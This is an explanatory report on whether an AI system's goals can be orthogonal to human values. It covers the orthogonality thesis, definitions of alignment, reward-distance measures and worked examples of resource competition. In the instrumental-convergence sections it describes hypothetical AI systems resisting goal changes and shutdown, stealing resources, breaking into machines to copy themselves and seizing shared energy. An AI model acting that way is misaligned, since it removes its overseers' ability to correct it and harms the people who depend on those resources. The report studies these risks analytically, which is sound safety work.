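# Orthogonal and misaligned AI: can a system's goals be neither for nor against human values?

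## What do "aligned", "misaligned" and "orthogonal" mean?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. A system is called aligned if it pursues what people want and misaligned if it does not. Some writers find this division too coarse and argue for a third kind of system, whose goals are neither for nor against human values. They call such goals orthogonal, after the geometrical term for lines at right angles. "Human values" is shorthand for what people want or would endorse on reflection, but people differ, and the phrase leaves open which people are meant.

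Whether the third kind exists depends a good deal on definitions. It does not help that "orthogonal" already had another meaning in the field.

### Goals, utility functions and option sets

A man wants fresh bread for breakfast. Eating the bread is his final goal, something he wants for itself. Waking early and carrying cash are instrumental goals, which he has only because they help him get the bread.

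A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes he likes better. Suppose fresh bread scores 10, a supermarket loaf 4 and no bread 0. The bakery has bread left on seven mornings in ten, and if it has sold out he goes without. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up, so walking to the bakery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The supermarket offers a certain 4. Classical decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, so he walks to the bakery. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that AI research has largely adopted the same picture: designers give a system something to maximise, and its intelligence lies in how well it does so.

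The man's option set consists of the outcomes he can bring about. The bakery shuts on Mondays, so on Mondays fresh bread drops out of the set and he goes to the supermarket, though his utility function hasn't changed. That function has no entry for his neighbour, who likes the same bread. He bears her no ill will, but when only one loaf is left, he takes it because her breakfast doesn't figure in his choice.

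### The orthogonality thesis

The older use of "orthogonal" concerns intelligence and goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, not wisdom about which goals to pursue. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. For example, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than the best human minds) could have counting grains of sand as its only aim. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

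If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality*, part of an online supplement to a book on AI risk, explains the basic argument using tiny titanium cubes. A person who badly needed the money could work out how to make cubes in great numbers, and would not stop on realising that cubes are boring. The mental machinery that works this out could also exist in a mind where the results drive action directly, without any payment. Such a mind might do very well in a written ethics exam, but its actions would still depend on its calculations about cubes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, separates a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, at least one possible agent design has such a goal. In the strong form, that agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, and the only difficulty it has in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself.

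The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper describes a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine does not hate anyone. In Arbital's account, it ranks actions by the number of paperclips that result and never computes anything about the value of human life, so it does not even disagree with people about that value. In the literature on AI risk, indifference means that people have no weight in the ranking, positive or negative. The man at the bakery is indifferent to his neighbour's breakfast in the same way, but he has far fewer possible actions to choose from.

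Müller and Cannon object to the orthogonality thesis because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a mind with more general intelligence than ours should be able to do the same. They think the thesis holds only for a narrower, instrumental kind of intelligence. The usual reply is that an agent judges any change of goals by the goals it has now. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not now want people to die. The reply works best for an agent with one clearly defined top goal. Bostrom concedes that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no such goal. A system trained on human writing might also lack one.

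A second objection comes from biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs. This is a reason to expect some pairings of intelligence and goals to be more common than others. It is a weaker reason to think the other pairings are impossible, which an objection would have to show to refute the thesis.

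The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Arbital points out that if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, people can build a kind AI, but they can also fail to. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that great skill at reasoning about means does not ensure that a system will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

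Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to be a much stronger claim than it is. The forum essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three claims that are often confused: that unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of it, and that intelligence gives almost no information about goals. Bostrom's paper defends only the first. The essay attributes the confusion partly to the name, since many people understand "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about mere possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, so the polls show little more than that readers can interpret the thesis in either sense.

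The newer use of "orthogonal" describes the relation between a different pair of things, a system's goals and human values. A superintelligence devoted to human happiness and one devoted to human misery would both fit Bostrom's thesis, but neither would have goals orthogonal to human values. The thesis allows for orthogonal goals but doesn't imply that they are likely, or that they are harmless. Bostrom argued in the same paper that an agent whose only final goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather resources and remove threats. This is an example of what he calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means.

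### What a system can be aligned with

Under one influential definition, from 2018, a system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. A household robot that fetches rye bread because it mistakenly believes its owner prefers rye to white is still aligned with him. Learning his actual preference would make the robot a better assistant without making it more aligned.

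This leaves open what "wants" refers to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets and argues for each mostly by pointing out faults in the ones before it.

- **Instructions.** The system does what a person tells it to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that.
- **Expressed intentions.** The system does what the person means. But people can mean to do foolish or harmful things.
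- **Revealed preferences.** The system goes by what the person's behaviour shows. Behaviour also reflects addiction and malice, and people with few opportunities often learn to want less.
- **Informed preferences.** The system does what the person would want if rational and well informed. This removes many errors, but a rational and well-informed person can still wish someone harm.
- **Interests.** The system does what is objectively best for the person. Stealing may be in someone's interest without being something they are entitled to do.
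- **Values.** The system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, chosen by a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

The choice of target matters for orthogonal goals because a system can be unrelated to one target and close to another. For example, a machine could ignore everything its owner says and still serve her interests well. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that calling a system aligned requires saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

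Definitions also differ on whether alignment depends on a system's behaviour or its motives. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception on which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour fits what its users or developers desire. Under the 2018 definition, alignment depends on what the system is trying to do. The two can conflict, as when Bostrom's pi-calculating agent helps people because that happens to be the best way to get more digits. The agent is aligned if judged by its behaviour but not if judged by its motives, and Bostrom warns that its conduct would change at once if it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

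### Where orthogonal goals fall

In its broad sense, "misaligned" describes a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If a company sets out to build an office assistant and ends up with a paperclip maximizer, the system is misaligned even though it is not hostile. In this sense, orthogonal goals that arise by accident are one kind of misalignment, and opposed goals, which treat harm to people as good in itself, are another. An orthogonal goal can also be an aligned one. If a mathematician builds a machine to compute pi and it tries to do only that, it is aligned with her, though most people have no stake in the digits.

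A narrower definition of misalignment leaves room for a third category between aligned and misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an experimental study of language models, defines misalignment for its tests as showing malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoting illegal or unethical actions. It deliberately excludes answers that are merely undesirable, such as a stated desire for more power. One of its 44 test prompts asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model that answered with lawful plans to build paperclip factories would presumably not count as misaligned, even though people would not want it to rule. The tests have no separate label for such answers.

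*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives another answer because its definition includes harm. A system is misaligned when its outputs cause harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. If a joke about death hurts someone because they are at a funeral, and the system had no information about the funeral, the joke is only a mistake. By this standard, an orthogonal goal becomes misalignment only once pursuing it does harm that the designers would not have accepted, so its classification would depend on what the system is able to affect.

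*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues against inferring misalignment from outcomes. An aligned system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none, so the paper proposes judging alignment against intentions or other targets fixed beforehand. That approach seems right for this report, because including harm in the definition would settle in advance whether orthogonal goals lead to harm.

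Another objection to the two-way division is that it counts too much as misaligned. If "aligned" means sharing someone's values in every detail, then every human is misaligned with every other, yet most of them get along. One response is to treat alignment as a matter of degree, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) does. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) goes further and scores misalignment across populations of people and machines. The scores depend on who is in the population and which problem is at issue, since two people may agree about one problem and conflict over another.

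The complaint shows that a difference in values need not be dangerous, and some writers build on it to argue that people and AI systems could live together through trade and law. But it applies to AI less well than it seems to. Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, where even people with very different personalities are close together. People who disagree about politics still mostly want food, safety and company, whereas a paperclip maximizer has none of these as final goals.

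### Goals of its own

A system with orthogonal goals also differs from a system with no goals of its own. Gabriel mentions a vision of AI as a tool that only carries out directions, which a person always supplies. The effects of such a tool depend on its user's aims, good or bad. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has its own aim and keeps it no matter who gives the orders. A system can store a description of a goal without having that goal. Bostrom suggests that a set of motivations may have to be part of how the system makes its decisions.

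Chess programs are an intermediate case. They have a goal of sorts, since they select moves that lead towards a win, and winning at chess has nothing to do with human welfare. But as Müller and Cannon observe, a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. It can choose only among chess moves. That is enough to explain why it is harmless, without reference to what its goal is.

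### Three readings of "orthogonal"

The claim that an AI system's goals are orthogonal to human values can still mean three things, and the man at the bakery can illustrate each one.

The system may be **indifferent**, giving no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to people. Indifference depends only on the system's utility function. Similarly, a man who is indifferent to his neighbour's breakfast remains so however much bread there is.

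An AI system's goals may be **uncorrelated** with human values, meaning that its ranking of outcomes has no statistical relation to the human ranking. Whether this is true depends on which outcomes are compared. For example, if two neighbours each want bread and the shop has plenty, whether one gets bread may be unrelated to whether the other does. But the best outcome for one is the worst for the other when there is only one loaf, even though neither person's goals have changed. Anyone who formally measures how similar two sets of goals are must therefore specify the set of outcomes.

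The system may instead be **non-interfering**, meaning that it leaves people no worse off than they would be without it. This describes the system's effects, which have to be compared with a baseline. For example, a man who takes a loaf of bread from a shop's shelf leaves his neighbour no worse off than if he had stayed in bed, provided that it was not the last loaf.

Indifference, non-interference and lack of correlation are different properties, and none guarantees the others. A paperclip maximizer with factories to run is indifferent to people but may interfere with them a great deal. A hostile system with no way to act on the world does not interfere. If a system's only goal is an even number of living people, its preferences have almost no correlation, over a wide range of population sizes, with a preference for more people or for fewer. But it is not indifferent to births and deaths,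 because whenever the count is odd it has a reason to add or remove a person.

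## Can two sets of goals be unrelated in an exact sense?

Indifference, lack of correlation and non-interference can each be defined mathematically, so we can check whether a particular system meets the condition. Suppose an AI system runs a computing centre on the edge of a village. Its only goal is to keep the machines running so that they can calculate digits of pi. The machines are loud, and we assume for simplicity that the villagers care only about quiet nights.

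Let U be the system's utility function and V the villagers'. Let h be the features of an outcome that matter to the villagers (here, the noise) and m all the other features (here, whether the machines run).

The system is indifferent if U depends on m alone, so that U(h, m) = U(h′, m) for every h, h′ and m. The pi system meets this condition because a night when the machines run gets the same score whether or not anyone in the village sleeps.

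Correlation requires something more, a probability distribution that fixes how much each outcome counts in the comparison. The correlation between U and V over that distribution is

ρ = (E[UV] − E[U] E[V]) / (σ_U σ_V),

where E is the average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It runs from 1, when U and V rise and fall together in a straight line, to −1, when one falls as the other rises. The goals are uncorrelated if ρ = 0. This is weaker than statistical independence, under which knowing V would give no information at all about U.

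Non-interference compares two outcomes, x with the system and b without it. The condition is that V(x) ≥ V(b), and if the villagers differ, it has to hold for each of them separately. A lot depends on the choice of b. If the site would otherwise be an empty field, the noise leaves the villagers worse off. If it would otherwise hold a sawmill that is just as loud at night, they lose nothing. (Some designers try to build a baseline of this kind into a system's goals, but here it serves only to judge the system's effects.)

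### Why none of the conditions implies another

Suppose first that the machines cannot run quietly, so each night is either noisy with the machines on or quiet with them off. The system is still indifferent, because noise does not enter its utility function. But whatever raises U lowers V, so ρ = −1, and compared with the baseline of an empty field, the system deprives the villagers of their sleep. Indifference therefore guarantees neither zero correlation nor non-interference.

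Zero correlation doesn't guarantee the other two properties either. Suppose a different system tries to provoke strong reactions of any kind. An evening in the village can be dreadful (V = −1), ordinary (V = 0) or delightful (V = 1), with equal probability, and the system's score U for these evenings is 1, 0 and 1. The average of U × V is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, and the average of V is also 0, so the correlation is zero. But the system is not indifferent to how people's evenings go, since its score depends entirely on that. It will arrange dreadful evenings if they are easier to arrange than delightful ones.

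Non-interference does not imply the others either, because even a hostile system leaves people no worse off if it cannot act on the world.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a practical reason to measure how similar two goals are. Their systems learn by trial and error to collect reward, and a reward function scores each step. For many tasks nobody can write a suitable function by hand, so developers train a model of it on human demonstrations or choices. They then need to know how much the learned function differs from the one they intended.

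Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that watching a trained system is not enough to tell whether its learned reward function matches the user's preferences. Suppose the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, C second and B last. While A is within reach, the system goes to A and looks perfectly reliable. If A later becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

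Subtracting one set of rewards from the other does not work well either. If a developer multiplies every reward by 100, the numbers change a great deal but the system's choices stay the same. Two sets of very small rewards with opposite signs differ only slightly, yet they rank everything in opposite order.

Gleave and colleagues' solution is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and EPIC treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in ways that cannot change which policy is best. One such difference is potential shaping. For example, a trainer might give a robot a bonus for each step towards a door and an equal penalty for each step away from it. In general, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is a discount factor that makes later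 rewards count for less. Over a long route these additions cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting point.

EPIC removes the shaping by converting each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The lower-case letters describe an actual step, in which action a leads from s to s′, and the capitals stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The terms inside the brackets offset any bonus attached to s or s′ and any constant added to all rewards. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a stated collection of steps, the coverage distribution. The distance between them is

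D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Equivalent rewards have ρ = 1 and a distance of 0. Opposite rewards have ρ = −1 and a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of √0.5, or about 0.71. (A distance of 0.5 corresponds to ρ = 0.5, so the halfway point on this scale does not mean that two goals are unrelated.)

A small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward lost by following the policy that is best for a different reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. K has to be large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that the trained systems actually take. The limit is much weaker at a distance of 0.71. But a large distance does not prove that there will be any regret. In an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the system does, even a system with exactly opposite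 goals causes no regret.

The choice of coverage distribution can also hide a serious difference. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Their reward function Mirage matches the true one almost everywhere but gives a higher reward near a spot far from the goal. On steps sampled from random movement, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. On steps from an expert that went straight to the goal, it was 0.00005. When the researchers mixed random and expert behaviour, the agent got round the wall and then strayed near the spot, and the distance rose to about 0.40. Agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward itself.

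Later work has mostly debated which steps a comparison should count. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. It proposes DARD, which accounts for how the environment responds to actions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still treats it as crucial that a comparison ignore differences that don't change which policies are best.

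### Goals as directions

Another way to compare goals returns to the geometrical meaning of "orthogonal". A policy can be represented by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is a point in a space with many dimensions. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward. A reward function therefore acts as a direction in the space, and policies that lie further along it earn more. The policies a system can follow fill a region with flat sides.

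*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the angle between two rewards after projecting both onto this region. The projection discards any part of a reward that no choice of policy can affect. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, at 180° they rank them in opposite order, and at 90° the goals are literally orthogonal. This closely fits the statistical reading, because the correlation between two lists of numbers is the cosine of the angle between them once each list's average is subtracted, and the cosine of 90° is zero.

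The projected angle agrees, up to constant factors, with every STARC metric. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues introduced these metrics in *STARC* (2023), partly to correct faults in EPIC. *STARC* shows that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically, whereas a STARC distance is zero exactly when the rankings agree. A STARC distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, so that regret is small if and only if the distance is small.

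In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that their measure, STARC, had a correlation of 0.86 with actual regret, while EPIC and DARD both reached 0.78. But STARC depends on how the environment works, so the same two reward functions can be at right angles in one environment and not in another. EPIC does not depend on the environment, which is useful when a developer doesn't yet know where a system will operate.

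Noisy measurement can also make related goals look more orthogonal than they are. Skalse and colleagues compared several rewards in a simulation of a robot arm that reaches for a target. They expected a randomly generated reward to be orthogonal to the true one. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for an equivalent reward, 1.38 for the random one and 1.71 for the negated one. With perfect measurement, the distances would have been 0, about 1.41 and 2. The order was right, but the estimates for the equivalent and negated rewards had both moved towards 1.41, the value for orthogonal rewards.

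### What happens when a system optimises

Goals at right angles still conflict over some choices. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger about pairs of rewards that never conflict, meaning that no two policies exist which they rank in opposite orders. In that case, either the two rewards rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same score. The geometry makes this plausible. Unless two directions coincide, some movement gains ground along one and loses it along the other. A system with real preferences that differ from people's will therefore disagree with them about at least one pair of policies, although it may never face that particular choice. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, maximising a goal that omits some of what people care about can be arbitrarily bad for them, a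 result that Skalse and colleagues also cite.)

How much the disagreement matters depends on how hard the system optimises. Karwowski and colleagues studied systems that maximise a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. If the angle between the two is below 90° and the system starts in the interior of the region of possible policies, the true reward rises at first. When the system reaches the edge of the region, it has to change direction and move along it, and further gains on the proxy can then lower the true reward. The researchers generated pairs of random rewards and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

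The same reasoning applies when the two directions are at a right angle. Steps along one then make no difference along the other, so at first the system's progress neither helps nor harms people. But this is guaranteed only until the system reaches an edge, after which the true reward can rise or fall. Goals that look neutral in a weak system may therefore not be neutral in a strong one, even if the goals haven't changed.

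High-dimensional geometry also gives some support to a third category. Karwowski and colleagues note that two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are very likely to be nearly orthogonal. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.01. If an AI system's goals were drawn at random, they would almost certainly be nearly uncorrelated with human values. However, training does not draw goals at random, and an angle near 90° does not rule out harm once the system has optimised hard.

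### Four outcomes

Adding two details to the village example shows how easily orthogonality can disappear. Suppose the computing centre now has a sound barrier, which blocks the noise when the barrier is up, and an alarm, which can ring when the machines are off. With these additions, four kinds of night are possible.

| Outcome | Villagers' utility | System's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines on, barrier up (quiet) | 1 | 1 |
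| 2. Machines off (quiet) | 1 | −1 |
| 3. Machines on, barrier down (noisy) | −1 | 1 |
| 4. Machines off, alarm ringing (noisy) | −1 | −1 |

If all four outcomes count equally, both utilities average 0. Their products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which also average 0, so ρ = 0 and the goals are at right angles. The goals are also independent, which is a stricter condition, because the machines run on half of the quiet nights and half of the noisy ones.

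Now the barrier breaks, and outcome 1 is no longer possible. Over the remaining three outcomes, each utility averages −1/3, and so does the product of the two. The numerator of the correlation formula is therefore −1/3 − 1/9 = −4/9. Each utility has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. Dividing −4/9 by 8/9 gives ρ = −0.5, even though neither utility function has changed. The system's favourite is now outcome 3, one of the two worst for the villagers.

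Other changes to the option set have different effects. The distance in the table below comes from applying the EPIC formula directly to the utilities.

| Available outcomes | ρ | Distance | System's choice | Villagers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0.71 | 1 or 3 | 1 or −1 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 3 | −1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 or 3 | 1 or −1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
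| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 or 3 | 1 or −1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Removing an outcome on which the two sides agree lowers the correlation, and removing one on which they disagree raises it. If only outcomes 2 and 3 are left, the same indifferent system is completely opposed to the villagers. Making an outcome rarer also changes the correlation. If outcome 1 has a weight of 10% and the others have 30% each, the correlation falls to −0.25.

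The table also shows that correlation can be a poor guide to behaviour. Removing either outcome 1 or outcome 4 gives ρ = −0.5, but if only outcome 4 is removed, the system can still choose a quiet night with the machines running. Correlation depends on every available option, while a system that optimises strongly chooses from the top of its ranking. Even with all four outcomes available, the system is indifferent between 1 and 3, so if raising the barrier took a little electricity away from the machines, the system would leave it down.

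Whether two sets of goals are orthogonal in the statistical sense depends on the set of options and the weight given to each outcome. One could try to remove this dependence by always comparing goals over every conceivable outcome, but a zero correlation that relies on outcomes nobody can bring about is a poor guide to how people will fare. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include steps that are impossible in training because they may become possible later, though they also warn that a very broad distribution wastes weight on things like teleporting.

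### Whose values?

So far all the villagers have had the same utility function. Real people have different ones, so a system may be neutral towards one group and opposed to another.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system's goals are consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which they are consistent with society's goals and take everyone affected into account. In the paper's example, Mark develops a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and the model also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he has set too narrow a goal and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the model is doing what he wants and social alignment has failed, though the model and its effects could be identical in both cases.

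In Korinek and Balwit's framework, the closest thing to interference is an externality, an effect on other people that they have not agreed to and are not compensated for. Korinek and Balwit do not think that every externality should be eliminated. If one company's AI system takes customers from a rival, the rival is worse off than it would be without the system, but most societies permit such competition when it is lawful and benefits consumers. The system can count as socially aligned even though it fails the test of non-interference for the rival. Strict non-interference would rule out a lot of ordinary economic life if it were the standard for whole societies.

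A group's preferences may also fail to form a single ranking. Suppose that one voter prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and another C to A to B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these cyclic preferences, so there is no V to correlate with the system's goals. Korinek and Balwit would hold AI systems only to rankings on which society generally agrees. On other questions, a system's choice neither follows nor violates social preferences.

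Such a choice is not necessarily neutral. Society may lack a settled view because its members feel strongly in opposite directions, and adding up their utilities can hide this. For example, the villagers might fall into three equal groups. One cares only about quiet, as before. Another owns shares in the computing centre and wants the machines on, so its utilities match the system's. The third pays higher electricity bills because of the centre and wants the machines off, so its utilities are the exact opposite. In the total, the shareholders' and bill-payers' utilities cancel out, leaving only the preference for quiet. Over the four outcomes, the system's goals then have zero correlation with the village's total welfare, but a correlation of 1 with the shareholders' goals and −1 with the bill-payers'.

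*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* makes a similar point about systems that work almost perfectly and transparently but serve one group at the expense of others. It treats this as misalignment along a separate axis from badly specified objectives or poor information. (Confusingly, the paper calls these axes "orthogonal", meaning that progress on one does not guarantee progress on another.)

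Kierans and colleagues compare agents in pairs, one issue at a time, instead of computing a single total. The misalignment score for an issue is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population have incompatible goals, weighted by how much they care about the issue. Their example involves a customer, a retailer and a recommender system whose only goal is to maximise the value of each purchase. For groceries, every pair has a conflict level of 0.1, and the score is 0.09. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, so the recommender's conflict level is 0.9 with the customer but 0.3 with the retailer, and the score rises to 0.42. The recommender's single goal is therefore nearly harmless to the customer on one issue and close to opposed on the other. The average score over both issues is 0.26, which is a poor guide to either. The researchers chose the conflict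 levels themselves to illustrate the method, so the example is not evidence about real shops.

Kierans and colleagues score neutrality differently from EPIC. In their basic model, an agent with no goal on an issue conflicts with nobody, so it scores 0, which means perfect alignment. Under EPIC, an uncorrelated reward function is 0.71 away from the human one, most of the distance to outright opposition. A paperclip maximizer's score in the pairwise model therefore depends on how the analyst divides up the issues. It has no goal on "human welfare", so it counts as aligned with everyone there, but it conflicts with almost everyone on "what to do with the world's steel". The model also doesn't include power, so an indifferent system that controls all the steel has the same weight as one that controls a single box of wire.

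## Do shared resources turn indifferent goals into opposed ones?

In the village example, the computing centre's goals became opposed to the villagers' only because a sound barrier broke. The main argument against a stable third category is that conflict does not need an accident of this kind, because a capable system will usually have a use for things that people need. The argument has five premises:

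1. The system has a goal and acts on it.
2. More resources would bring it more of what it wants.
3. People need some of the same resources.
4. The system gives no weight to what happens to people.
5. It can take the resources at a cost smaller than the gain.

If all five premises are true and the system chooses the option it ranks highest, it takes what people need and leaves them worse off, even though none of the premises involves ill will. The conclusion depends on all five, so a critic only has to refute one to defeat the argument.

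### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives an early version of the argument, to refute the idea that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a conference talk about the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will steal resources, break into other machines to copy itself, and resist being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

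Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. They include drives to improve oneself, protect one's utility function from changes, avoid destruction and acquire resources. The basic resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), which he thinks are useful for almost any goal.

Omohundro expects machines to pursue their goals consistently because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and without them it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. This supports the first premise for systems that can improve themselves, but much more weakly for systems that can't.

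Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. This is true of chess programs, but Omohundro's robot can buy books and break into computers.

Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. He discusses five means that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do something as a means without feeling an urge to do it, as when they fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble.

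Bostrom defends the second premise mostly by describing what mature technology would allow. A system could turn almost any matter or energy into computers, backups or defences, which would serve almost any goal. Even a system that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to collect resources elsewhere, for example to calculate better ways of using the planet. He adds that human beings might be threats to such a system and are certainly physical resources. How widely the thesis applies is disputed. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test it for agents whose desires are chosen at random.

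### Dividing 100 units of energy

To see how much each premise matters, suppose a dam supplies 100 units of energy a day. The villagers use 80 for heating, light and cooking, and the computing centre uses the other 20. The system that runs the centre still values only digits of pi.

If every unit of energy yields the same number of digits and taking energy has no downside for the system, it takes all 100 units. It also takes all of them when returns diminish. Suppose its utility is the square root of the energy it uses. The hundredth unit then raises its utility only from 9.95 to 10, but the system still takes that unit because its utility doesn't include the villagers' loss.

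Now suppose the system is satisfied at 30 units, so that any further energy adds nothing to its score. It takes 10 units from the villagers and leaves them 70. This removes the premise that more resources bring more of what it wants, though only above 30 units. Strictly speaking, the system would be just as satisfied with 100 units as with 30, so some slight cost or inconvenience has to stop it there. Uncertainty can also undo the limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and keeps using extra resources to check that it has made them properly. (Whether designers could make an AI system's wants reliably satiable is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

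In a third version, the system's utility always rises, but taking energy also uses energy because the villagers guard their power lines. Suppose that taking y units uses up y²/80 units. The system takes energy until the next unit would use up more than it adds, which happens at y = 40. It uses up 20 units in the process and ends up with 40 for its digits, and the villagers keep 40. The premise that the system can take resources using less than it gains fails here, but only for the villagers' last 40 units.

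| Variation | Premise that fails | System uses | Villagers keep | Lost in taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility always rises, taking is free | None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfied at 30 units | More resources bring more of what it wants | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Taking y units costs y²/80 | Taking costs less than it gains | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Taking costs twice as much, y²/40 | Taking costs less than it gains | 30 | 60 | 10 |
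| Taking costs half as much, y²/160 | None | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| System adds 10√p to its score when villagers keep p units | It gives no weight to people | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The cost of taking things protects the villagers less when the system is better at taking them. When the cost falls from y²/80 to y²/160, the villagers go from 40 units to none, although the system's goal is the same. In the last row, the system cares about the villagers to some extent but still leaves them with less than a third of what they had.

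The remaining premise is that people need the same resources as the system. If the centre's machines ran only on a fuel that nobody else could use, the villagers would keep their 80 units no matter how much fuel the system used.

### Conflict without hostility

When all the energy is used, every unit the system gains is one the villagers lose. If each side's utility rises by a fixed amount per unit, the correlation between their goals is −1. If some energy can instead go unused and every possible division counts equally, the correlation is −0.5. In this statistical sense, shared resources turn indifferent goals into opposed ones.

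The system's aims haven't become hostile, though. A hostile system that valued darkness in the village for its own sake would cut the power even if its machines ran on a separate fuel. It might also use two units of energy to deprive the villagers of one. The indifferent system would do neither, since neither would gain it any digits. Separate supplies, locked gates and wants that have a limit can therefore protect people from an indifferent system where they would not stop a hostile one.

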